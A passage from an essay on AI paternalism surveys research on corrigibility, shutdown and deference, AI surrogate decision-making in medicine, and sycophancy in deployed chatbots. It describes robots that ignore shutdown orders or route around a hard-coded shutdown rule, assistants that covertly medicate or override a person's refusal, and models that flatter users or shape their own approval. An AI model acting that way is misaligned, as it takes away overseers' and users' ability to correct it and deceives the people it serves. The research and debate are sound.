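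Overriding someone can also make what they tell the assistant less reliable. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support people's long-term well-being, notes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, an urge to resist pressure. A man who finds a tablet in his porridge might start telling the assistant whatever will make it go away. By the formula, his less reliable answers would then justify overriding him more often. If he had been right 90% of the time, deferring would have been worth 2.8 more than overriding on every later occasion, so an assistant that considers only today's breakfast can lose much more than it gains.

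### How obedient the best robot is

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns about a person from their orders. In its version of the assistance game, the person orders an action at each step, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot either obeys or does something else.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person does make mistakes, the robot must sometimes disobey, which gets them more of what they want than a robot that always obeys would. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed an order only when that order was the best action available. Disobedience eventually helped the most erratic people most, though the robot also took longest to learn what they wanted.

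This robot has no view of its own about what is good for anyone. It learns about the person's wishes only from the person, yet it still overrides them.

These results depend on the robot having the right model of what people can care about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed.

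This is because such a robot follows an order only if some preferences it considers possible would make that order the best choice. Suppose the assistant's model of the man covers his health, his time and his money but leaves out dizziness. He does better on all three with the tablet in his porridge, so no preferences in the model could explain a refusal. The assistant will therefore treat every refusal as a mistake, even if he refuses every morning for a year.

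As precautions, Milli and colleagues suggest that designers include more features than seem necessary and have the robot estimate preferences by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, without regard to the robot's earlier beliefs. Such a robot is at least as likely to follow someone's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of their preferences. Its actions also don't depend on its estimate of the person's reliability, so a low estimate of the man's judgment wouldn't by itself lead it to override him.

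The robot can also test its model by obeying the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if it had learned from that order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

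### Errors the robot cannot detect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates a gap in the test with a robot that can't tell two actions apart. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The person keeps choosing the better action, but the robot records both actions under one label, so it seems to predict the person perfectly and passes the test. When it starts acting for itself, it picks the worse action every time.

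Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The −50 outcome then happens in 5% of games, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

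Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better and ignores the order. The robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as in the off-switch game, and assumes they give the right order more than 99% of the time, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the fault. Carey argues that for uncertainty alone to keep a robot obedient, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far more than any real program could compute.

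### When neither side knows everything

An AI might act unasked even when the person makes no mistakes, because each may know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this situation with a perfectly rational person and an AI that share the same goal.

In their example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0.

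| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. She loses the chance to stop the old code on version 2.0, where it does little harm, but whenever the assistant asks, she can tell that it has the new code.

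An AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues show that an AI may nonetheless defer less when the person learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the woman could see only the first digit of her version number. When she could see the whole number, its best policy was to run one kind of code without asking, and the average result rose from 1 to 1.33.

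Conversation has similar effects. An AI can always leave the decision to the person if it can tell them everything it knows, but it has no need to if the person can tell it everything they know. When neither can share everything, letting the AI send just one more kind of message can change it from always waiting for the person's decision to rarely doing so.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked. Extra information can lead this person to make worse decisions, so the assistant may do better by keeping them less informed. Doctors once withheld diagnoses from patients for much the same reason.

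How worrying this is depends on the case. The woman had asked for the files to be deleted, so running harmless code without asking her again barely interferes with her. The man with the tablets has asked for nothing, but if the assistant has his blood test and he knows how dizzy he feels, the same reasoning could lead it to treat him without asking for some test results and to ask first only for others. Garber and colleagues assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff and that the game lasts one round, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the shared payoff may not include everything the person cares about. The best policy in the game isn't the best one for the man if he cares who decides and the payoff covers only his health.

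### What happens when the robot has finished learning

*Problem of fully updated deference* describes how the robot in the off-switch game can do better than wait for people's decision by learning what they know and then acting without them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Because the robot can predict this, it may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning, so that it can later act on what it learns.

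An assistant in the man's home could go through the same process over a year as it reads his messages, measures his blood pressure and learns how he makes decisions. If its confidence about the tablets rises from 80% to 99%, he has to be right 98% of the time for it to defer, up from 67%, so he loses his influence over the decision even though his judgment is no worse.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn any more about what people want by watching them. But then it would also believe that it can't learn anything from seeing them reach for the off switch, so it would have no reason to let them use it.

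*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short debate about this between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks what the colour is and then makes red paperclips.

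Russell replied that an AI could end up like this only if its designers had given every other human wish a probability of zero. With broader starting beliefs, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If its final model of human wishes differed from the truth by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what a perfect model would have given them, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that with any learning rule people now know how to write, its best guess at that point would be far from what people value.

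The disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. Milli and colleagues' robots with missing features show that this can happen in quite ordinary ways. An assistant with no concept of dizziness has, in effect, given the man's real reason a probability of zero. Leaving out one feature can make a model wrong by much more than 0.1%, which weakens Russell's reassurance, though it doesn't make a catastrophe likely. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) raises two further doubts about whether such systems would defer. They may not value learning, and even if they do, they may not learn people's actual preferences.

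So a system that learns people's preferences can also override them, even if it is built without any concern of its own for their welfare. Its justification, unlike that of a carer with a theory of the good life, would be that it is giving the man what he really wants. This is weak paternalism, since it leaves his ends alone. But the system has inferred those ends itself, and if it has inferred them wrongly, it will impose an aim he doesn't have and treat his protests as mistakes.

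### Deference as a rule

One reply is that when a competent adult refuses something that mainly affects him, the assistant should accept his refusal without making this calculation.

By the assistant's own figures, this rule leaves the man 0.8 worse off on average at q = 0.6. But if the true chance of benefit is 50%, overriding him is worth −5 and deferring is worth −1, so the rule leaves him 4 better off. If the assistant is overconfident in this way more than one time in six, he does better under the rule.

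A rule to defer works even when an assistant misjudges its own reliability. A defender of calculation can correctly answer that an assistant which knew how often it was overconfident would lower its 80% estimate and defer without a rule. But this only helps an assistant that can judge its own reliability. Carey's faulty robot couldn't, and Milli and colleagues' robots could do so only by running the extra test.

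Designers could instead make the assistant count every ignored refusal as a harm to the man. In the porridge example, a penalty of just over 1.8 would be enough, but if the stakes were ten times higher, it would have to exceed 18. Whatever the fixed penalty, a sufficiently confident assistant would still override him if the stakes were high enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a kind of utility in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Ranking his refusal above everything else in this way would amount to a rule.

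A system may have reasons to get round a rule it has been given. When Carey's robot was hard-coded to obey the shutdown command, the person could order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeyed, which was worth 0.9 on average. But when Carey gave the robot a route that avoided the states in which the command worked, the faulty version took it and the disaster returned. Similarly, an assistant that has to obey a "no" can easily avoid one by not asking.

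Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to gain by continuing, the robot still avoids the command whenever avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit. Carey would put the rule in a small, separate piece of code that engineers could check thoroughly, and give the rest of the system no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it. He thought such a system was feasible but did not design one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method of altering a goal so that an AI pursuing it will let people change that goal. According to the paper, the method works for any goal, whereas the off-switch result holds only for an AI that is already trying to serve people.

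The rule also has to cover more than refusal, because an assistant that may mislead the man about what the tablets do could get his agreement without breaking it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore treats following commands, keeping the off switch within people's reach and telling them the truth as separate requirements. A workable rule would require the assistant to ask before doing anything to the man's body or food, answer honestly when he asks about the drug, and do nothing if he refuses or doesn't reply.

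This rule requires less than obedience. Milli and colleagues' obedient robot follows every order, including harmful ones, whereas an assistant under this rule only has to hold back when told to. It can still refuse to help him do something dangerous, and it can tell him that he is making a mistake. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should have a fiduciary duty to its users, like a lawyer's duty to act in a client's best interests. It considers whether an assistant with that duty would refuse to advise a user on the best vape because vaping is unhealthy, and concludes that the assistant should be an adviser and not a moral authority. Refusing purely for the user's own good could also be paternalistic, but unlike hiding a tablet in someone's porridge, it would leave the user free to look elsewhere.

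Deference alone does not make an assistant useful either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a system can accept human control without doing people good on balance, and vice versa. An assistant that always accepts a refusal may still give bad advice or ask the wrong questions. Without concern for the man, it would not look for a drug that leaves his head clear.

The hardest part of the rule to write is the condition that he is competent. Milli and colleagues note that a car should give way to an owner who takes the wheel because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Somebody has to decide which refusals count. If the assistant decides, it could treat a refusal as proof that he is confused, which would bring back everything the rule was meant to exclude. It would help to limit the assistant to checking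 whether he understands what the drug does and what may happen without it, and to leave any finding of incapacity to a doctor or someone else he has chosen.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define what it means for a person to flourish, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. The rule settles this for a competent adult deciding about his own body, but not for someone who can't understand the question.

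## Deciding for people who cannot be asked

A rule that an assistant must accept a competent adult's refusal does not cover people who can neither refuse nor agree. Doctors have long had to treat such people, including newborns and patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia.

### Three standards for one patient

When adults can't decide for themselves, doctors and families generally apply three standards in order. They first follow any instructions the patient gave while still competent, usually in a written advance directive. If there are none, or they don't cover the situation, they use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces this standard to respect for autonomy, since reconstructing a patient's decision is a way of respecting their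 autonomy when they can't decide. If nobody can tell what the patient would have chosen, doctors and families use the best interests standard, which means choosing whatever does most for the patient's welfare.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A family can therefore be sure of the answer and still doubt that they should act on it.

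The best-known example of such doubt is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no obvious order and didn't seem to remember names, yet Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) asked what should happen if Margo had years earlier signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

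Her directive rules out the antibiotics. Her best interests seem to favour them, because she enjoys her days and the infection would kill her. The result of substituted judgment depends on how we imagine her choosing. The woman who signed the directive would refuse, but she might have changed her mind if she had known how contented she would be.

Dworkin argued that Margo's autonomy and her welfare both favour following the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. As *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* summarises his view, it would be cruel to put Margo through a chapter of life she did not want, even if she no longer remembers why.

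The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She has also warned that people who sign directives may not foresee what living with dementia would be like for them (University of Virginia School of Law, *Dresser*).

Dworkin's argument also assumes that Margo is the same person when she signs the directive and when she later paints with dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he conceded that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if personal identity does not survive dementia. The directive would then be one woman's instruction to let another die. Dresser's doubt about foresight is harder to answer, because it applies even if Margo remains the same person. It has less force when the person who signed had nursed a parent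 through dementia and knew what she was refusing.

### How well families guess

Substituted judgment depends on someone correctly guessing what the patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their 2006 review of 16 studies that tested such guesses. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator if they became unable to decide, for instance in a coma after a stroke. Separately, each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, predicted the patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

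A coin toss would answer about half of such yes-or-no questions correctly. If a treatment's possible gain is twice its possible loss, then under the earlier formula for deferring, someone must be right two-thirds of the time, so the average surrogate only just qualifies.

Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. Several studies found doctors less accurate than surrogates.

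Surrogates may also rely partly on their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their mistakes may have come from accepting more or less risk than their partner would.

All 16 studies used hypothetical cases, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The 68% figure may therefore not apply to everyday care. It could also be too high for real emergencies, when surrogates are frightened and grieving. Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% did so unpredictably, so a surrogate who knew exactly what someone wanted last year could be wrong today.

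Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want lifesaving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

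A rule can predict people's treatment wishes well because most people agree about the extreme cases. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicted refusal would be right about those people and wrong about everyone else. Relatives who were right equally often might spread their mistakes more evenly between the two groups.

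### A model of one patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a refined version of this rule, a computer program that would predict a patient's choice from the answers of people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would ignore her own values and reasons.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues instead proposed a language model for each patient. Developers would further train an existing model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They could give the medical records more weight by training on them more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her family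 to have.

In their example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based program might find that most women like her would refuse it, but her own writings might suggest that she would want it.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model would be no use whether or not the woman had said what she would want after a brain injury. If she once wrote to a friend about this, her family should read that message, because training blends it with everything else she wrote and loses whom she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on patterns in its general training data but express them in her style, and her family may mistake a guess about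 people in general for her own view. Marchegiani would have AI search her writings for relevant passages and show them word for word, with dates and sources, leaving her relatives and doctors to decide.

In an intermediate case, the woman may never have mentioned brain injury but have written hundreds of messages about her faith, her independence and her grandmother's last months. No single message settles the question, but statistical prediction is well suited to combining weak clues. Marchegiani's system is easier to check, though, which matters more while nobody knows how accurate the predictions are.

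In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that their model could cite evidence too, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. That would help if the email were real and the family could read it. But a language model can also produce a convincing reason that played no part in its prediction.

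Other critics point out that people post flattering versions of their lives and that small changes in a question can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they write advance directives, and that the wording of a question affects human surrogates too.

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often under-document the wishes of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A patient without an order might want resuscitation, or might not have trusted his doctors enough to discuss it.

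In April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal, but researchers had tested some relatives of it:

- *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers to predict whether Swiss participants would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. All of its models did better than the participants' partners. Its developers included two critics of the personalised predictor, Starke and Jox.
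- Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 some choices by simulated cancer patients and asked it to predict others.
- Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, repeated the exercise with simulated kidney patients whose preferences differed more from one another.
- The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that learns what matters to people by taking them through medical scenarios.

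| Predictor | Evidence about the person | People tested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates | Personal acquaintance | 2,595 pairs | 68% |
| Machine learning | Survey answers | 1,811 | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, cancer treatment | 28 earlier choices | 50, simulated | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, kidney transplants | 5 earlier choices | 605, simulated | 80.0% |
| Singapore prototype | Responses to scenarios | Not reported | 86.7% agreement |

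These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the questions differed in difficulty. Simulated patients also choose according to a statistical formula, which probably makes them easier to predict than real ones. The Singapore figure is hard to interpret without the number of participants. If participants saw the system's suggestion before answering, the figure is partly a measure of how persuasive the system was. None of these systems learned from a person's own writings, so the central idea of the 2024 proposal remains untested.

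### Whether care is received as care

Even a predictor that was right 90% of the time would lead to the wrong treatment for one patient in ten, and that patient could not complain. Gopnik and Christian describe care mainly from the carer's side, but other writers have asked what the person receiving care contributes.

The philosopher Nel Noddings argued in *Caring* (1984) that care is complete only when the person cared for receives it as care, though they don't have to say thank you. A baby can respond by settling when his father picks him up, and a pupil by going back to her own work with new energy. Crushing a tablet into a man's porridge fails this test even if the tablet helps him, because he doesn't know anyone has done something for him.

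Margo can respond to some of her care. If she relaxes when a nurse sits with her and pulls away from a needle, her carers can infer that she likes the company and dislikes the needle. But they can't learn this way whether she would want to survive pneumonia, because she can't understand the question. A patient in a deep coma can't respond at all, and neither can people who will be born two centuries from now.

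In the same book, Noddings accepted a difficult consequence of her view, that she was not obliged to care for starving children in distant countries because she could not complete that relationship without neglecting people closer to her. It seems better to treat a person's response as evidence of whether care is going well than as a condition for owing them care. Otherwise we would owe the least to the people least able to respond, much as we would under strict reciprocity.

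The political theorist Joan Tronto first divided care into four phases. People notice a need, take responsibility for it, do the work, and see how the person cared for responds. The response may show that the carers misread the need or created a new one, in which case they have to start again. Tronto later added a fifth phase, caring with others, in which citizens divide the work of care on terms they can trust. She sees paternalism as a constant danger, because carers easily come to think they understand people's needs better than the people themselves do.

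### From phases of care to procedures for AI

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, have turned Tronto's phases into six principles for AI, set out in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*. Tang argues that care suits relations between people and AI because it "assumes this asymmetry from the start", and compares a good carer to a gardener who works at the speed of the garden.

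| Principle | What it asks of an AI system or its designers |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Notice the needs of different people, using tools that bring in voices others might miss |
| Responsibility | Accept being held to account |
| Competence | Act in ways that are feasible and work in the particular setting |
| Responsiveness | Change course when the community objects |
| Solidarity | Help people with different views communicate and cooperate |
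| Symbiosis | Serve a community as a shared good, with limits on what the system takes |

Responsiveness corresponds to Tronto's phase of receiving care. It turns a carer's habit of watching for a reaction into a procedure in which people give feedback and the system must adjust.

Tang (2026) illustrates the approach with a public deliberation in Taiwan about scam advertisements. Eighty-five percent of the participating citizens endorsed the main package of recommendations, and the rest said they could live with it. Tang reports that advertisements impersonating real people had fallen by 94% within a year. This is encouraging, but Tang doesn't separate the effect of the deliberation from that of the measures, which the government might have adopted anyway.

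The citizens could also speak for themselves, whereas Margo couldn't take part in such a meeting. Her neighbours might decide, after a fair discussion, that care homes should spend less on residents like her. A system that faithfully followed the community's wishes would then be responding to everyone except the person it was looking after. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* describes the six principles as sufficient for an AI to foster civic care, but none of them establishes who should speak for a person who can't.

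### Loyalty that a court can enforce

The law often appoints someone to decide for people who cannot be asked. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance is a fiduciary, meaning he has power over another person's affairs and owes her loyalty in using it. He may not profit at her expense, must take reasonable care and must account for what he does. These duties are one-sided even if the trust pays him, because they don't weaken when the child has nothing more to offer.

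*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) uses fiduciary duty as an example of how legal standards could guide AI. Contracts, like designers' rules for an AI, can't cover every situation, so lawyers use broad standards and work out what those standards require in new cases. Nay proposes that AI could learn to do the same from legal data, including court opinions. He considers law a more legitimate source of values than developers' beliefs because it comes from a democratic process, though he admits it partly reflects who has held political power.

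A child's trustee has reason to be careful because a guardian can take him to court and a judge can remove him. An AI trained on cases about trustees would learn the same standard of conduct, but nobody could hold it to that standard as a guardian can unless the law gave someone the right to inspect its decisions and stop it.

Loyalty also protects people better against selfishness than against honest mistakes. Two devoted trustees could disagree about Margo's antibiotics, each convinced that he was serving her. A court could settle the disagreement, but only if someone brought it there in time. A mistake that led to her death could not be corrected afterward, unlike a financial loss, which a trustee may be able to repay.

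### What each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | What it needs | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reception as care (Noddings) | A response or later verdict from the person | A patient who never regains consciousness |
| Responsiveness (Tronto) | A response, and an act that carers can still change | An operation that has already removed an organ |
| The 6-Pack of Care | Feedback from those affected, or a representative for those who can't give it | A community that overlooks a silent member |
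| Fiduciary duty | A representative with the power to demand an account | A guardian who gets all her information from the trustee |

If nobody can say what a patient wants, carers can at least try to avoid doing anything they can't undo. Doctors sometimes use a time-limited trial, in which they begin a treatment, agree with the family on what would count as success, and stop on a set date if it isn't working. A cautious assistant could recommend a trial like this for the woman whose family disagrees about tube feeding.

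But always preferring the reversible act isn't neutral between Margo and her carers. They can stop antibiotics tomorrow but can't reverse her death, so they would treat every infection and never follow her directive. An AI rewarded for increasing her empowerment would have the same tendency, because death would leave her with no options. Reversible treatment is a good way to gain time when more evidence may arrive, such as a lost directive or signs that the patient is waking up. When no more evidence is likely, delaying the decision amounts to deciding to treat.

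### When a helper produces its own approval

Carers often justify a decision by what the person will say later. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious man, for example, hopes the man will be glad when he wakes. One possible test for AI would likewise count an intervention as justified if the person eventually approves.

Many patients never give a verdict on the decision made for them. Earp and colleagues (2026) add that even a recovered patient may not say what he would have said before he fell ill, because the illness or the treatment may have changed him. Verdicts also come only from patients who survive, so a patient can later approve of having been treated but never of having been allowed to die. A system that tried to maximise approvals would therefore lean towards treatment.

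An AI system that shapes a person can also shape whether that person approves of what it did. Suppose an assistant directs a boy's education for ten years, choosing what he reads and many of the people he meets, and at twenty he thanks it. The more likely he would have been to thank it after a bad upbringing, the weaker his thanks are as evidence that his upbringing was good.

| What the assistant has done | He approves of a good upbringing | He approves of a bad one | Chance it was good if he approves | Chance it was bad if he complains |
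|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left him to form his own standards | 90% | 30% | 75% | 88% |
| Taught him to approve | 95% | 90% | 51% | 67% |

In the second case, his approval is more likely but proves almost nothing. A complaint is still informative because he made it despite his training. Anyone overseeing such a system should pay more attention to complaints than to approval.

The assistant could do all this without intending to, because training that rewards later approval could favour lowering the boy's standards. Parents shape their children's standards too, but most children also meet teachers, friends and grandparents who disagree with their parents. An assistant that chose all of these people could remove that check.

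Margo's contentment also comes from a change in her, but her disease caused that change, and nobody changed her to win her approval. Dresser can therefore count her contentment in favour of treatment. It would be weaker evidence if the care home had drugged her to make her agreeable.

Later approval would be more reliable if somebody other than the system asked for it, after telling the person what the system did and what else it could have done. The man with the tablets might be pleased with his blood pressure until he learned that they had been put in his porridge. Researchers could also compare people who received different treatment. If both groups were equally grateful, their gratitude would not be evidence that either treatment was better.

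An adult can also approve an intervention in advance, for example by authorising his assistant to contact his daughter if he becomes confused. He does so before the intervention can affect his judgment, but years of conversation with the assistant may already have influenced him. He may also fail to foresee how he will feel, as Dresser warned.

An infant can't authorise anything in advance, so someone has to represent him while he grows up. That person needs her own knowledge of the child and the power to overrule the AI assistant. A grandmother who hears about him only from the assistant can't tell whether it is treating him well.

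## What assistants in use do: flattery, overriding and asking

Developers already train chatbots partly on users' approval, although they collect it seconds after an answer rather than years later. Current assistants therefore offer some evidence of how well approval tracks what is good for people. They also give some idea of whether a system will go along, argue or ask a question when a person wants something unwise.

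### A reward for being liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

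OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier admission by OpenAI that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

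A system that learned only from people's choices would have made the same mistake, since the people who tried the model chose it. But users' reactions also helped correct the mistake. OpenAI spent the weekend after the release monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was convinced something was wrong. Its reliance on users' first impressions was more of a problem than its decision to listen to them.

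### How often models take the user's side

*ELEPHANT* (2025) compares advice from eight language models with advice from people. It defines sycophancy in social terms, as going too far to protect the image someone wants to have of themselves. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, far more often than people did. Validation isn't always a fault, since someone who has just lost a parent may need comfort more than analysis.

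The stronger evidence comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. When readers decided the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 42% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 18% for one model to 65% for another, so developers evidently have some control over it. *ELEPHANT* also examined collections of human preferences that developers use in training, and found that they implicitly reward sycophancy.

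Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 questions and statements. The models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of 2,000 posts from the same forum, although readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions in another set of 6,560 statements, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. These rates exclude answers that neither approved nor disapproved. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be a gap in percentage points.

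The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it was not wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Reddit's readers are not a moral authority, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used the judgments of paid online workers. Such tests may also not reflect what ordinary users see, because researchers often send questions through a programming interface instead of the chat window. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a difference between the two routes, using 1,000 of *ELEPHANT*'s posts and 1,000 quarrels told once from each side. The test with quarrels doesn't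 depend on Reddit's judgments, because a model that agrees with both sides is plainly siding with whoever is talking.

### Whether people preferred the worse answer

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed for their part in a quarrel, then read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had set up one version of the chatbot to affirm people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another not to.

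Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows the difference the flattering version made.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
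| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor the label made a significant difference to these results, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. People who wrote to the other person in the quarrel apologised or admitted fault 75% of the time after an unflattering reply and 50% of the time after a flattering one.

Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair, even though it had only repeated their own view. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's view of the quarrel, which is presumably a large part of what people need from an adviser.

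In the imagined quarrels, it is reasonable to conclude that these people preferred an answer that served them worse, at least by the standard of Reddit's readers. That conclusion is harder to draw from the live chats, because nobody had judged who was right. Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Every reply either approved or disapproved, because people tended to read a neutral one as approval, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. They also measured what people intended to do that day, not whether the friendship recovered.

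Even so, the results are bad news for anyone who hopes to learn what is good for people from which answer they like.

### Regret and ratings in real conversations

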